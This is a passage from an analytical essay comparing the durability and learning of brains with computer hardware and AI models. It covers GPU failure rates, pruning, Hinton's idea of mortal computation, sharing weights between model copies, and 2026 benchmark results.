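The first figure, which *TrainMover* (2024) cites, is surprisingly short. At Llama 3's rate, a job with 1,024 GPUs would run for about 50 hours between interruptions, so reliability can differ about sixfold between clusters. The last figure, 18 minutes, is also uncertain. Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate in one place and production data in another, and at their rate for 32,000 GPUs, a job with 100,000 would be interrupted every 50 minutes. Either very large clusters have additional ways to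 fail, or the 18-minute figure is too pessimistic.

After a failure, every GPU normally reloads the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. At 100,000 GPUs this takes up to 10 minutes, so a cluster that fails every 18 minutes does useful work only 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues divided the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops, and once repaired, the group copies the current parameters from the others. This cut the pause to 3 minutes and raised the useful time to 80%. The researchers expect little effect on model quality, but they tested that with only 256 GPUs.

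### Disks and silent errors

Disks are more reliable than GPUs. Backblaze, a company that stores customers' backups, reported that its roughly 300,000 hard disks failed at a rate of 1.57% a year in 2024. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 disks would lose about four a day. Storage companies expect this, so they spread each file over several disks, with enough redundant data to rebuild whatever was on a failed one.

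A failed disk is usually obvious, but a processor can give a wrong answer without reporting an error. In 2021 Meta engineers described one that calculated the integer part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. A program was using the result as a file's size, so it treated the file as empty and lost the data. Alibaba researchers tested more than a million processors and reported in 2023 that about 3.6 in every 10,000 made silent errors. The codes that protect stored bits don't catch these errors, because the answer is already wrong when it is stored.

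In AI training, one silent error can spread to every GPU when the GPUs combine their results. Six of Llama 3's interruptions came from such errors. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that one occurred every week or two during Gemini training. In Meta's newer job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers, and finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. To find faulty servers, the team now runs identical training on many servers and looks for any whose results differ.

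*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that in three months ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, recorded 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones, which gave no clear signal. It presents these figures alongside a job on 9,600 GPUs that did useful work 97% of the time. The counts probably cover many jobs, because a single job could hardly have achieved that while failing every three minutes. They still suggest that about one failure in seven is hard to notice.

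### Wear and obsolescence

Chips wear out. Electric current slowly shifts metal atoms in their finest wires, and repeated heating and cooling cracks solder joints. But some chips last for decades. The computers on the space probe Voyager 1 had been running for 46 years when a faulty memory chip made the probe's data unreadable in late 2023. The fault affected about 3% of one computer's memory, and engineers restored the data over the following months by moving program code to other parts of that memory.

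Companies disagree about how long GPUs stay useful, mainly because the answer affects their reported profits. Spreading a GPU's cost over six years instead of three lowers the expense a company reports each year. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. That November the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by overstating how long their hardware stays useful, since Nvidia releases new products every two to three years.

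Burry's argument is about obsolescence, which doesn't stop a GPU from working. If GPUs failed at a constant rate of 4% to 11% a year and nobody could repair them, about half to four-fifths would still work after six years. Wear may raise the failure rate in later years, so the true share could be lower.

Whether a working GPU is worth keeping depends on what else could use its space and electricity. An Nvidia H100, the type Meta used for Llama 3, draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 13 cents an hour. If the data centre has spare power, the owner can run the GPU profitably as long as customers pay somewhat more than that. If not, it may be worth replacing the H100 early with a newer GPU that does three times as much work per kilowatt. Chips don't always become obsolete quickly, though. Google said in 2025 that some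 of its own AI chips were still fully in use after seven or eight years.

### Living with one hemisphere

Failure rates don't show how much damage a system can take. For brains, the most striking evidence of this tolerance comes from hemispherectomy, an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons remove or disconnect one half of the cerebrum, usually in a child.

In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues studied six adults in their twenties and early thirties who had undergone the operation between the ages of three months and 11 years. All six had good language skills and functioned well. The researchers scanned them at rest to measure which brain regions became active together, and compared the results with scans of six similar adults and a database of 1,482 others. Connections within networks such as those for vision, movement and attention were about as strong as in intact brains. Connections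 between networks were stronger than usual, which may help the remaining half compensate, although a study of six people at rest can't establish that.

These six people aren't typical, because the researchers chose people who were doing well. In 2022, Michael Granovetter and colleagues tested about 40 people with one hemisphere on recognising faces and words. They averaged more than 80% correct whichever hemisphere they had lost, but did significantly worse than people with both. After the operation, patients also usually have a weak hand and can't see one side of their visual field.

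The operation also differs from sudden damage to a healthy brain. Disease has often impaired the removed half for years, so the other half may already have taken over some of its work. A child's brain also has years to reorganise. An adult who loses a few cubic centimetres of the left hemisphere in a stroke can permanently lose fluent speech. How much damage a brain can tolerate depends on where the damage occurs, how quickly and at what age.

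### Removing weights and layers

Researchers can damage a trained network more systematically by pruning it, which means removing parts of it, usually to make the model smaller and faster. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh pruned OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Their method goes through the model layer by layer, sets selected weights to zero and adjusts the others to keep the layer's output nearly the same. It removed 50% to 60% of the weights with little effect on how well the model predicted text. Deleting the smallest weights without adjusting the rest had badly damaged the model by the time 30% were gone.

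Language models can also lose whole layers and keep some of their abilities. In 2024 Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed consecutive layers from several models, choosing those whose removal changed the signal least, and then briefly retrained the models. Multiple-choice scores held up until between about a fifth and a half of the layers were gone, depending on the model, and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. Multi-step arithmetic got worse much sooner, so the multiple-choice scores overstated how much ability was left.

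A much smaller change can do far more harm. Also in 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that setting a single weight to zero in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters made it produce nonsense and answer questions no better than guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights lowered its accuracy by only a few percentage points. In a trained network, as in a brain, the effect of damage depends heavily on where it occurs.

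After damage, living neurons change their connections without outside help, whereas a pruned model stays as it is until someone retrains it. But people can restore the model's original weights exactly from a copy, which surgeons cannot do for a brain.

### Computing with broken parts

Damage to a model's weights is different from damage to the chip that runs it. Chip manufacturers allow for some faulty circuits. Nvidia's A100, for example, has 128 small processors but uses only 108, so the company can switch off defective ones and still sell the chip. But if a part fails later, the usual remedy is to replace the whole GPU.

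A chip announced in September 2026 learns to compensate for its defects. According to the University of Hong Kong's *HKU Researchers Break the Capacity Limit of Brain-Inspired Associative Memory*, Can Li, Chengping He and colleagues built an associative memory, which, like Hopfield's network, retrieves a complete pattern from part of it. It stores its weights in 64-by-64 grids of memristors, tiny resistors that keep the resistance they were last set to.

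During training, the algorithm measures the particular chip's defects and adjusts the weights to compensate. The team reports about twice the storage capacity of the best earlier design, and up to 95% fewer devices for the same work. They say the memory stays reliable when "a large fraction of the hardware fails", but they don't give the fraction in the announcement, so the result is hard to compare with losing a hemisphere or half a model's weights. Training around known defects is easier than tolerating new ones, and weights fitted to one chip's defects may work less well on another chip.

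### The part and the whole system

Yearly rates allow a rough comparison of the parts:

| Part | Loss or failure per year |
|---|---|
| Neuron in the neocortex | About 0.13%, averaged over adult life |
| Hard disk at Backblaze | 1.57% |
| GPU in Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs | About 4%, including faults that a restart can fix |
| GPU in Llama 3 training | About 11%, including faults that a restart can fix |

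A neuron is about 30 to 80 times less likely to die in a given year than one of these GPUs is to have a fault. One reason is that a neuron constantly replaces its proteins, while a GPU can't rebuild a worn wire.

A system's lifespan differs from that of its parts because it depends on whether one failure stops everything and whether anyone can replace the failed part. A brain keeps working for decades despite losing tens of thousands of neurons a day, whereas a training cluster may stop every few hours. But the cluster resumes within minutes, and its owner can keep replacing parts for as long as they are available and worth the cost. The US tax agency's main file on individual taxpayers dates from the 1960s and has outlasted the machines that first held it. Nobody can replace a brain's worn-out cortex, and the longest documented human life is 122 years.

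The brain's parts therefore last longer than a computer's, and it runs longer without stopping, but a computer system that people maintain can outlast a brain. Bostrom's claim is right about maintained systems but wrong about microprocessors, which often have shorter working lives than neurons.

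## Whether knowledge can outlive its hardware

The contents of a computer system can outlast its hardware because people can copy them onto new machines. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped introduce backpropagation, thinks copying also gives digital systems a large advantage over brains in learning. Others think general intelligence may require knowledge that is tied to one body.

### Mortal and immortal knowledge

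In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Hinton contrasted two kinds of learning machine. Digital computers keep software separate from hardware, so the same weights work on any suitable machine. He called this knowledge immortal because it survives the loss of a machine as long as someone has stored the weights. The other kind is an analog machine that learns to use unmeasured variations in its own parts. He called its computation mortal because what it has learned is lost when it breaks.

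Suppose an artificial synapse multiplies its input by an adjustable setting and by a fixed factor that varies with manufacturing. On one chip the factor is 1.2 and training produces a setting of 0.5, for a strength of 0.6. On a second chip the factor is 0.8, so the copied setting gives a strength of only 0.4, and matching the first chip would require a setting of 0.75. A network might tolerate one such error, but copying all the settings would make nearly every strength wrong.

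In a 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton says that seeing the strengths of all the connections in someone else's brain would do him no good, because his own neurons work slightly differently and are connected differently.

Knowledge tied to one piece of hardware can still spread through teaching. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, suggests that a younger analog computer could learn to imitate an older one's outputs, a method called distillation. If the older computer rates a picture as 90% likely to be a cat, 9% a dog and 1% a truck, the younger one can learn the right answer and also that cats look more like dogs than like trucks. But Hinton calls this kind of teaching slow and painful.

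Hinton says that immortality requires digital computers to use a lot of energy and be manufactured precisely. An analog machine could run on very little power, and Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture he gave in Hobart, adds that brains can grow cheaply while chips require a specialised factory. The drawback of mortal hardware is that backpropagation needs an accurate description of what the hardware computes, which nobody has for a machine full of unknown quirks. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm doesn't need this description, because each layer adjusts its own weights so that its activity is high for real examples and low for fake ones. He concedes in the abstract for CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) that backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware.

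### Kleiner's definition

Hinton explained mortal computation mostly by example, and *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) proposed a formal definition. It starts from a processor's instruction set, the list of basic operations that programs can use. A computation is immortal if it can be built from a set of reference computations, such as the operations in an instruction set, by ordering them and combining their results. A computation is mortal if no such set exists. Any system that runs an immortal computation must be able to perform its reference computations, and any processor with the right instruction set can run the program.

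Taken literally, this definition makes every computation immortal, because each one is trivially a combination of itself. The definition must also require that a whole class of hardware can perform the reference computations, a condition Kleiner gives only in the surrounding text.

Kleiner also notes that Hinton's idea has two possible meanings. A mortal computation might be one that a Turing machine could perform, but whose details no outside programmer fully knows. Or it might use properties of the hardware that no Turing machine has. Which meaning is right affects whether anyone could ever copy a brain's knowledge. If it is the first, someone who measured the quirks of both chips could convert the setting of 0.5 into 0.75.

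Kleiner's main argument is that consciousness, if it is a computation at all, must be a mortal one. It requires the stronger meaning, because it assumes that programmers can write any Turing computation as a program and that all programs are immortal. Hinton emphasises unknown variations in the hardware, which fits the weaker meaning at least as well.

In *Hinton*, the gears to ascension (2023), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, proposed a way to copy such hardware. Engineers could scan the old chip, use a trained program to convert the scan for a new chip, and then train the new chip to imitate the old one's outputs. The copy would be inexact, but better than one made by imitation alone. Nobody can yet do this for a human brain, and researchers have not even mapped its synapses.

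### How much copies can share

Copies of a model pool their learning by averaging. During training, each copy reads different text and calculates how it would change every weight. The computers average these changes and apply the result to all the copies:

change in each weight = (change from copy 1 + … + change from copy n) ÷ n

If training on one copy's text would raise a weight by 0.3 and training on another's would lower it by 0.1, both copies raise it by the average, 0.1. They remain identical, and each has learned from text that only the other processed.

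Hinton estimates that a sentence conveys about 100 bits. This agrees with the figure of 1 bit per character used for the typist, if the sentence has 100 characters. In the Hobart lecture he compared it with two digital agents sharing a billion bits:

10⁹ bits ÷ 100 bits = 10 million

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that a person remembers about a billion bits from a lifetime. Someone speaking at 10 bits a second would need more than three years without a break to convey that much.

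Hinton put the advantage at billions of times in the interview, based on a trillion weights, but the abstract for his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol puts it at millions. All these comparisons measure information in two different ways. The 100 bits for a sentence leave out whatever a listener could have predicted, but the figure for the weights counts every digit of every number, even those that convey nothing new.

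For most of the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the copies together processed about 16 million tokens between exchanges. If each token contained 3 bits the model had not predicted, the copies could have learned at most 48 million bits from that text. Sending a 16-bit change for each of the model's 405 billion parameters takes about 6.5 trillion bits, roughly 135,000 times as much. But 48 million bits still equals 480,000 of Hinton's sentences, so the advantage remains very large after this correction.

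### The case for mortal computation

Ororbia and Friston (2023) argue in *Mortal Computation* that the way to achieve artificial general intelligence may be to build machines whose knowledge is inseparable from their bodies. Their reasons concern energy, the body, self-maintenance and death.

The argument about energy begins with a principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit requires at least

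k × T × ln 2 ≈ 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

at room temperature, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This limit applies equally to brains and digital chips, and reading a bit from the memory beside a GPU takes roughly a billion times as much. Ororbia and Friston's more practical point is that moving data between memory and processor uses nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic. But avoiding this cost doesn't require mortal knowledge, as the gears to ascension also pointed out. Chips such as IBM's NorthPole avoid much of it and still run weights that anyone can copy.

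Ororbia and Friston also cite an estimate that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours. A 20-watt brain would take about 7,300 years, or around a hundred lifetimes, to use that much. But one training run serves every copy of the model, while each person has to learn from the beginning. With more than about a hundred copies, the training energy per copy is less than a brain uses in a lifetime, not counting the energy needed to run the copies.

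The argument about the body draws on evidence that people partly reactivate their senses and movements when they think about things they have experienced. If so, the body shapes how people think. But having a body is different from having knowledge that only one body can use. A factory could install the same software in a thousand identical robots, each of which would sense and move for itself.

Self-maintenance is closer to the centre of their theory. An organism repairs itself, keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings, and seeks information that helps it survive. Friston's free energy principle describes this as acting and learning to keep what the organism senses close to what it expects. The need to survive could explain where an organism's goals come from, which many accounts of intelligence don't explain. But a robot could look for electricity and repair its own joints while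 a copy of its software was stored elsewhere. Bacteria also maintain themselves without anything like general intelligence, so self-maintenance is not enough to produce it.

Finally, Ororbia and Friston suggest that the prospect of death gives life purpose and leads people to teach the next generation. This is the only one of their reasons that depends directly on being mortal, since a system with a backup has less to lose. The prospect of death may explain why people pass on what they know, but that doesn't show that a system without this motive would be unable to learn. A system that can copy its knowledge also has less need to teach.

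None of these steps shows that general intelligence requires mortal computation. To show that, Ororbia and Friston would need to identify a kind of learning that fails because people can copy the result. They write cautiously that, for artificial general intelligence, "it may be necessary to consider mortal computation".

### Learning during training and during use

"Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said in 2023, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. This describes training well but is misleading about most models in use, whose parameters stay frozen after release. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) similarly reports the AI researcher Richard Sutton as saying that most machine learning transfers human knowledge to "static, non-learning AI".

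In March 2026, the Korean news site OhmyNews published a critique of Hinton's claim, arguing that his language leads the public to think chatbots in different data centres learn from their users and instantly share the results. According to the critique, chatbots seem to learn because a program saves earlier conversations and puts them back into the model's input, while the weights stay the same. This explanation is correct for most current chatbots.

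OhmyNews goes further, arguing that sharing such learning would be unrealistic, partly because training might raise a weight on one server and lower it on another. Averaging already resolves conflicts like this throughout training. The objection is stronger when copies learn separately for a long time before anyone combines them. In 2023, Prateek Yadav and colleagues merged models trained on different tasks and found that performance fell partly because training had pushed some weights in opposite directions. Resolving these disagreements before merging improved the results. The same year, Arthur Douillard and colleagues showed that eight groups of computers training separate copies could do about as well with an exchange every 500 steps as with one at every step.

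The critique also says that there would not be enough computing power to learn from users in real time, but it bases this largely on estimates from a chatbot. A narrower system already did something similar in 2025, when Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported updating its autocomplete model several times a day using data on which suggestions programmers accepted. The company retrained one model centrally and distributed it, so the copies did not learn directly from one another. Autocomplete also gives an unusually clear signal of success, which most conversations lack. As OhmyNews notes, a company would have to filter out jokes, errors and malicious messages before training on conversations.

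### The same parameters, different answers

Hinton often says that copies on different machines do exactly the same thing. OhmyNews objects that parallel hardware often produces slightly different results even when the stored weights are identical to the last bit.

Rounding is enough to cause this. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on its design or on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) identifies batch size as the cause of such differences when a model runs on a single GPU.

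A tiny difference can change which word the model rates as most likely, and the new word then affects everything that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models in 12 set-ups that varied the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises the results at the usual 16-bit precision. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, or about three questions out of 30, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models' answers to nearly every problem diverged within about the first 100 tokens.

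OhmyNews is therefore right that the copies don't behave identically, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) confirms that changing the GPU model, driver or software library can alter the computed numbers. But OhmyNews overstates the role of the order in which machines handle random numbers. The models in the 12 set-ups diverged even though they always chose the most likely token, which involves no random choice.

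Engineers can also remove the differences, though with some drawbacks. Using 32-bit numbers largely eliminates them. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that gives the same results whatever the batch size, but it slows the main multiplications by about 20% and works only within one type of GPU. The 2026 paper on GPU architectures describes a method that also gives identical results across different types, by using only arithmetic operations that follow a common standard.

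Hinton's argument allows for small numerical differences between machines. Copies of a model in training calculate their weight changes from different text, and those changes already differ by far more than rounding errors do. A model moved to another GPU may miss a few questions it previously got right, but it keeps nearly all of its knowledge. By contrast, one person's synaptic strengths would be useless in another person's brain, because its neurons connect differently.

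### Keeping a retired model usable

Storing a model costs little, since a trillion parameters fit on a 2-terabyte disk. Running it also requires a description of the network's structure, the table that turns text into tokens, and software that works on the available hardware. Its behaviour in a product may also depend on the instructions and tools the company supplied with it. If the original GPUs are no longer available, engineers can rewrite the software for newer ones, although the outputs may differ slightly.

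Keeping the model ready for the public costs much more than storing it. Its 2 terabytes of weights would fill the memory of at least 11 Nvidia B200 GPUs, which the company could otherwise use for a newer model. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as it exists, it would preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly. It said it still retires models because the cost and complexity of offering them grow roughly in proportion to their number. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, the company kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request.

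OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after complaints, and announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw it from ChatGPT the following month. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. A model can therefore disappear from use while its weights still exist. If the company has never released the weights, only the company can bring the model back, and Anthropic's promise to preserve weights lasts only as long as Anthropic does. Models with published weights are less likely to be lost, because anyone with enough storage can keep a copy.

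### Whether copying makes a system more general

According to the summary of the Hobart lecture, Hinton thinks that sharing knowledge between copies explains why GPT-5 holds thousands of times more knowledge than a person, even though it has only about 1% as many connections. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need more than 120,000 years to read that much. Training many copies in parallel reduced this to months.

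But averaging the changes from a thousand copies gives the same result, apart from rounding, as one copy calculating its change from all the text. A single computer that was fast enough could therefore learn everything the copies learn. Pooling makes a model more general only by letting it learn from more varied material in the time available. That is a large practical benefit, since no single machine could read so much text in a useful time.

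Copying a finished model doesn't add to its knowledge, though it can help with problems whose answers are easy to check. If one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Real copies do less well than this because they share the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes. If a problem is beyond the model's ability, more attempts don't help. Copies with frozen weights can share notes but have no newly trained skills to pool. If developers find a reliable way for a deployed model to keep learning, copies could pool that learning too, and experience from a million different jobs could make the shared model more general than any one copy's experience would.

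## Whether general ability has needed a brain's structure

Copying a trained model only spreads abilities it already has, so the dispute over structure depends on what a single model can do. Today's models have adjustable connections, as brains do, but no dendrites, neuromodulators or activity between tasks, so their results directly test whether general intelligence requires those features.

### What models did in 2026

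METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. A model may finish a 10-hour task in minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

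The same multiple on this scale can represent different gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks taking 2 minutes. A tenfold rise from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, so the small differences in difficulty below that point don't explain it.

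The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of work. It uses 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and small games. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11 hours. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The index leaves out physical work and projects that require discussion with the client, so it measures finished digital products, not whole jobs.

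Also in November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a program that checks every step. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, so this is good evidence against the idea that models only repeat their training text. But it is evidence of depth in one field where a computer can check the result, and a mathematician took part, so it provides little evidence about breadth or independence.

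Models do worse when nobody can check success automatically. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. A 27-hour time horizon would suggest a much higher rate. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 35% for launching them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

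These results badly weaken the claim that a brain's structure is necessary, because systems running on GPUs now have most of the abilities that the claim's defenders once thought were out of reach for computers. The results don't quite refute the claim if general intelligence is defined as requiring success at most tasks and continued learning, because a system that fails more than half of a set of freelance projects, and whose parameters are frozen after release, isn't yet a clear counterexample. The functional view gains the most support, since mathematical reasoning at the highest level evidently doesn't need neurons.

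The view that hardware favours machines has more limited support. Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, turning it into a version a computer can check. Human mathematicians began a similar project in 2024 with funding for five years. But the model may have used what they and others had already formalised, and speed helps only with work the model can do.

### How much data learning takes

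Language models still need far more experience to learn than people do. In *Hostages*, an essay on the future of mathematics, Mordecki (2026) estimates that a person encounters 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood, while the largest models train on about 10¹³, or 10,000 to 100,000 times as many. The estimate for people is plausible, since someone who hears 15,000 words a day has heard about 110 million by the age of 20, and a keen reader encounters many more.

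Part of that gap comes from what developers want the model to know. A person with a billion words of experience can't discuss tax law, virology and Icelandic grammar. A fairer test would give a model only as much text as a child gets and test it only on what a child learns. The BabyLM Challenge was set up to do this. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words for the two standard tracks. Entrants may go through the text up to ten times and use as much computation as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), so a model in the larger track can train on a billion words, counting repeats.

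The 2024 winner, a transformer by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, was trained on 100 million words. Given pairs such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim", it chose the grammatical sentence about 86% of the time. Individual people agree with the expected answers about 89% of the time. But the model scored only about 58% on a test of basic knowledge about objects and people, where guessing gives 50%. A standard network can evidently learn most of a language's grammar from roughly as many words as a child hears, but not much about the world.

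The entrants have improved their models mainly by changing the training task. Charpentier and Samuel combined predicting the next word with filling in hidden ones. The 2025 winner on the 10-million-word track adjusted which words it hid as training went on. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) describes the search for such economical methods as one of the challenge's aims, because training on trillions of words is expensive. These gains suggest that the transformer's structure doesn't determine how much data it needs, at least for grammar.

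Children also see, touch and move. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. At 5 million bits a second, the rate of compressed high-definition video, that is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ bits. Ten trillion words of text, at five characters a word and one bit a character, contain about 5 × 10¹³. By this count the child has received almost six times as much information as the model. But children born blind learn to speak about as well as others, so visual data can't be the main reason that people need so few words.

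Evolution may partly explain why children learn quickly. On this account, a newborn is like a partly trained model, and childhood is like the brief further training that adapts the model to a task. The genome holds at most 6 billion bits, too few to pass on much detailed knowledge. But it could pass on a good learning rule and a plan for the brain's wiring, and the brain's structure would then be part of the reason children learn quickly.

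The gap in data therefore moderately supports the weak form of the structural view, which is that a machine unlike a brain can reach general intelligence but needs more of some resource. Nobody has isolated the part of the brain's structure responsible for the gap.

### Moving a body

Robotics was long the field in which machines compared worst with animals, but the gap is now closing quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test in which models control simulated robots, compared with 27.6% for the previous version and 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ran the test itself, and controlling a robot in simulation is easier than in a real kitchen, where objects slip and motors wear. Fable 5.2 also scored 89.3% on part of a test of using ordinary computer programs, which suggests that it is still better at using software than at controlling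 robots, though the two tests may differ in difficulty.

The lag has two plausible causes. One is that models have had little data to learn from, since the internet contains trillions of words but few records of the forces and joint angles involved in picking up a cup. The other is structural. Balancing or catching requires corrections within hundredths of a second, but a large model has to fetch all its weights from memory for every step. Engineers address this by adding a second, smaller network. In 2025 the robot maker Figure described a system in which a network with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, and another with 80 million parameters moves the joints 200 times a second.

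That division somewhat resembles the one between the cortex and the faster circuits of the cerebellum and spinal cord, though Figure's engineers may have chosen it simply because big networks are slow. Either way, the memory bottleneck has affected the design without preventing the robot from working. A score that more than doubles from one version to the next is also hard to reconcile with a fixed limit, so robotics is weak evidence for the structural view and is becoming weaker.

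### Birds, elephants and whales

Animals provide a different test, because capable brains have evolved with more than one structure. In mammals, the cortex is a sheet with up to six layers. The corresponding part of a bird's brain, the pallium, is mostly arranged in clusters of cells, and for much of the 20th century many scientists took this as a sign that birds acted largely on instinct.

In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of 28 bird species with the same method that researchers had used on human brains. Parrots and songbirds had about twice as many neurons as monkeys with brains of the same mass, and a large share of them were in the pallium. The figures for mammals in this table come from earlier and later counts by the same method:

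| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

A raven has about 155 million neurons per gram of brain, nearly three times as many as a person. Close packing shortens the distances that signals travel, which partly makes up for the brain's small size.

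In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight hand-raised ravens a set of tests designed for primates, covering quantities, causes, social cues and the tracking of hidden objects. At four months old, the ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on everything except the spatial tasks. Chimpanzees probably have about 6 billion neurons in the cortex, five times as many as ravens have in the pallium. The sample was small and unusual, though, and harder tests might show differences that these simple ones missed. Ravens also use a narrower range of tools than apes do.

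Bird and mammal brains are more alike than they look. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues found that nerve fibres in parts of the pigeon and owl pallium run in columns and layers much like those in mammalian cortex. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues reported in 2025 that similar sensory circuits in birds and mammals develop from different places and at different times, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. Intelligence may therefore depend on a certain pattern of connections but not on a six-layered cortex.

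Total brain size can be a poor guide to general ability. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found in 2014 that an elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as a human's, but that about 98% of them are in the cerebellum, perhaps because controlling a trunk takes so many. The elephant's cortex has twice the mass of a human's but about a third as many neurons.

Ranking animals by cortical neurons alone would put people first, except that some whales may have more. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human figure in the table. They counted cells in sampled slices of tissue, a method that gives about 20 billion for people, so the real ratio is probably less than two to one. Other researchers expect far lower numbers in whales and doubt the estimate. If the estimate is right, having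 many cortical neurons isn't enough to produce human abilities. But pilot whales have no hands for making tools or keeping written records, so they may have more general ability than anyone has found a way to test.

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. A 2015 analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores.

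This is moderately good evidence against the claim that one particular layout is necessary, and it fits the functional view. But a crow and a chimpanzee both think with neurons, dendrites and neuromodulators, so comparing them can't show whether a chip could think without these. The animal comparisons are also slight evidence against the argument that machines will surpass people because they can have more parts. An elephant has 171 billion more neurons than a person but doesn't reason better, and adding transistors to a machine without the right organisation might not improve its reasoning either.

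### Models built from a fly's wiring

Researchers can test structure more directly by copying it. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer would either find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

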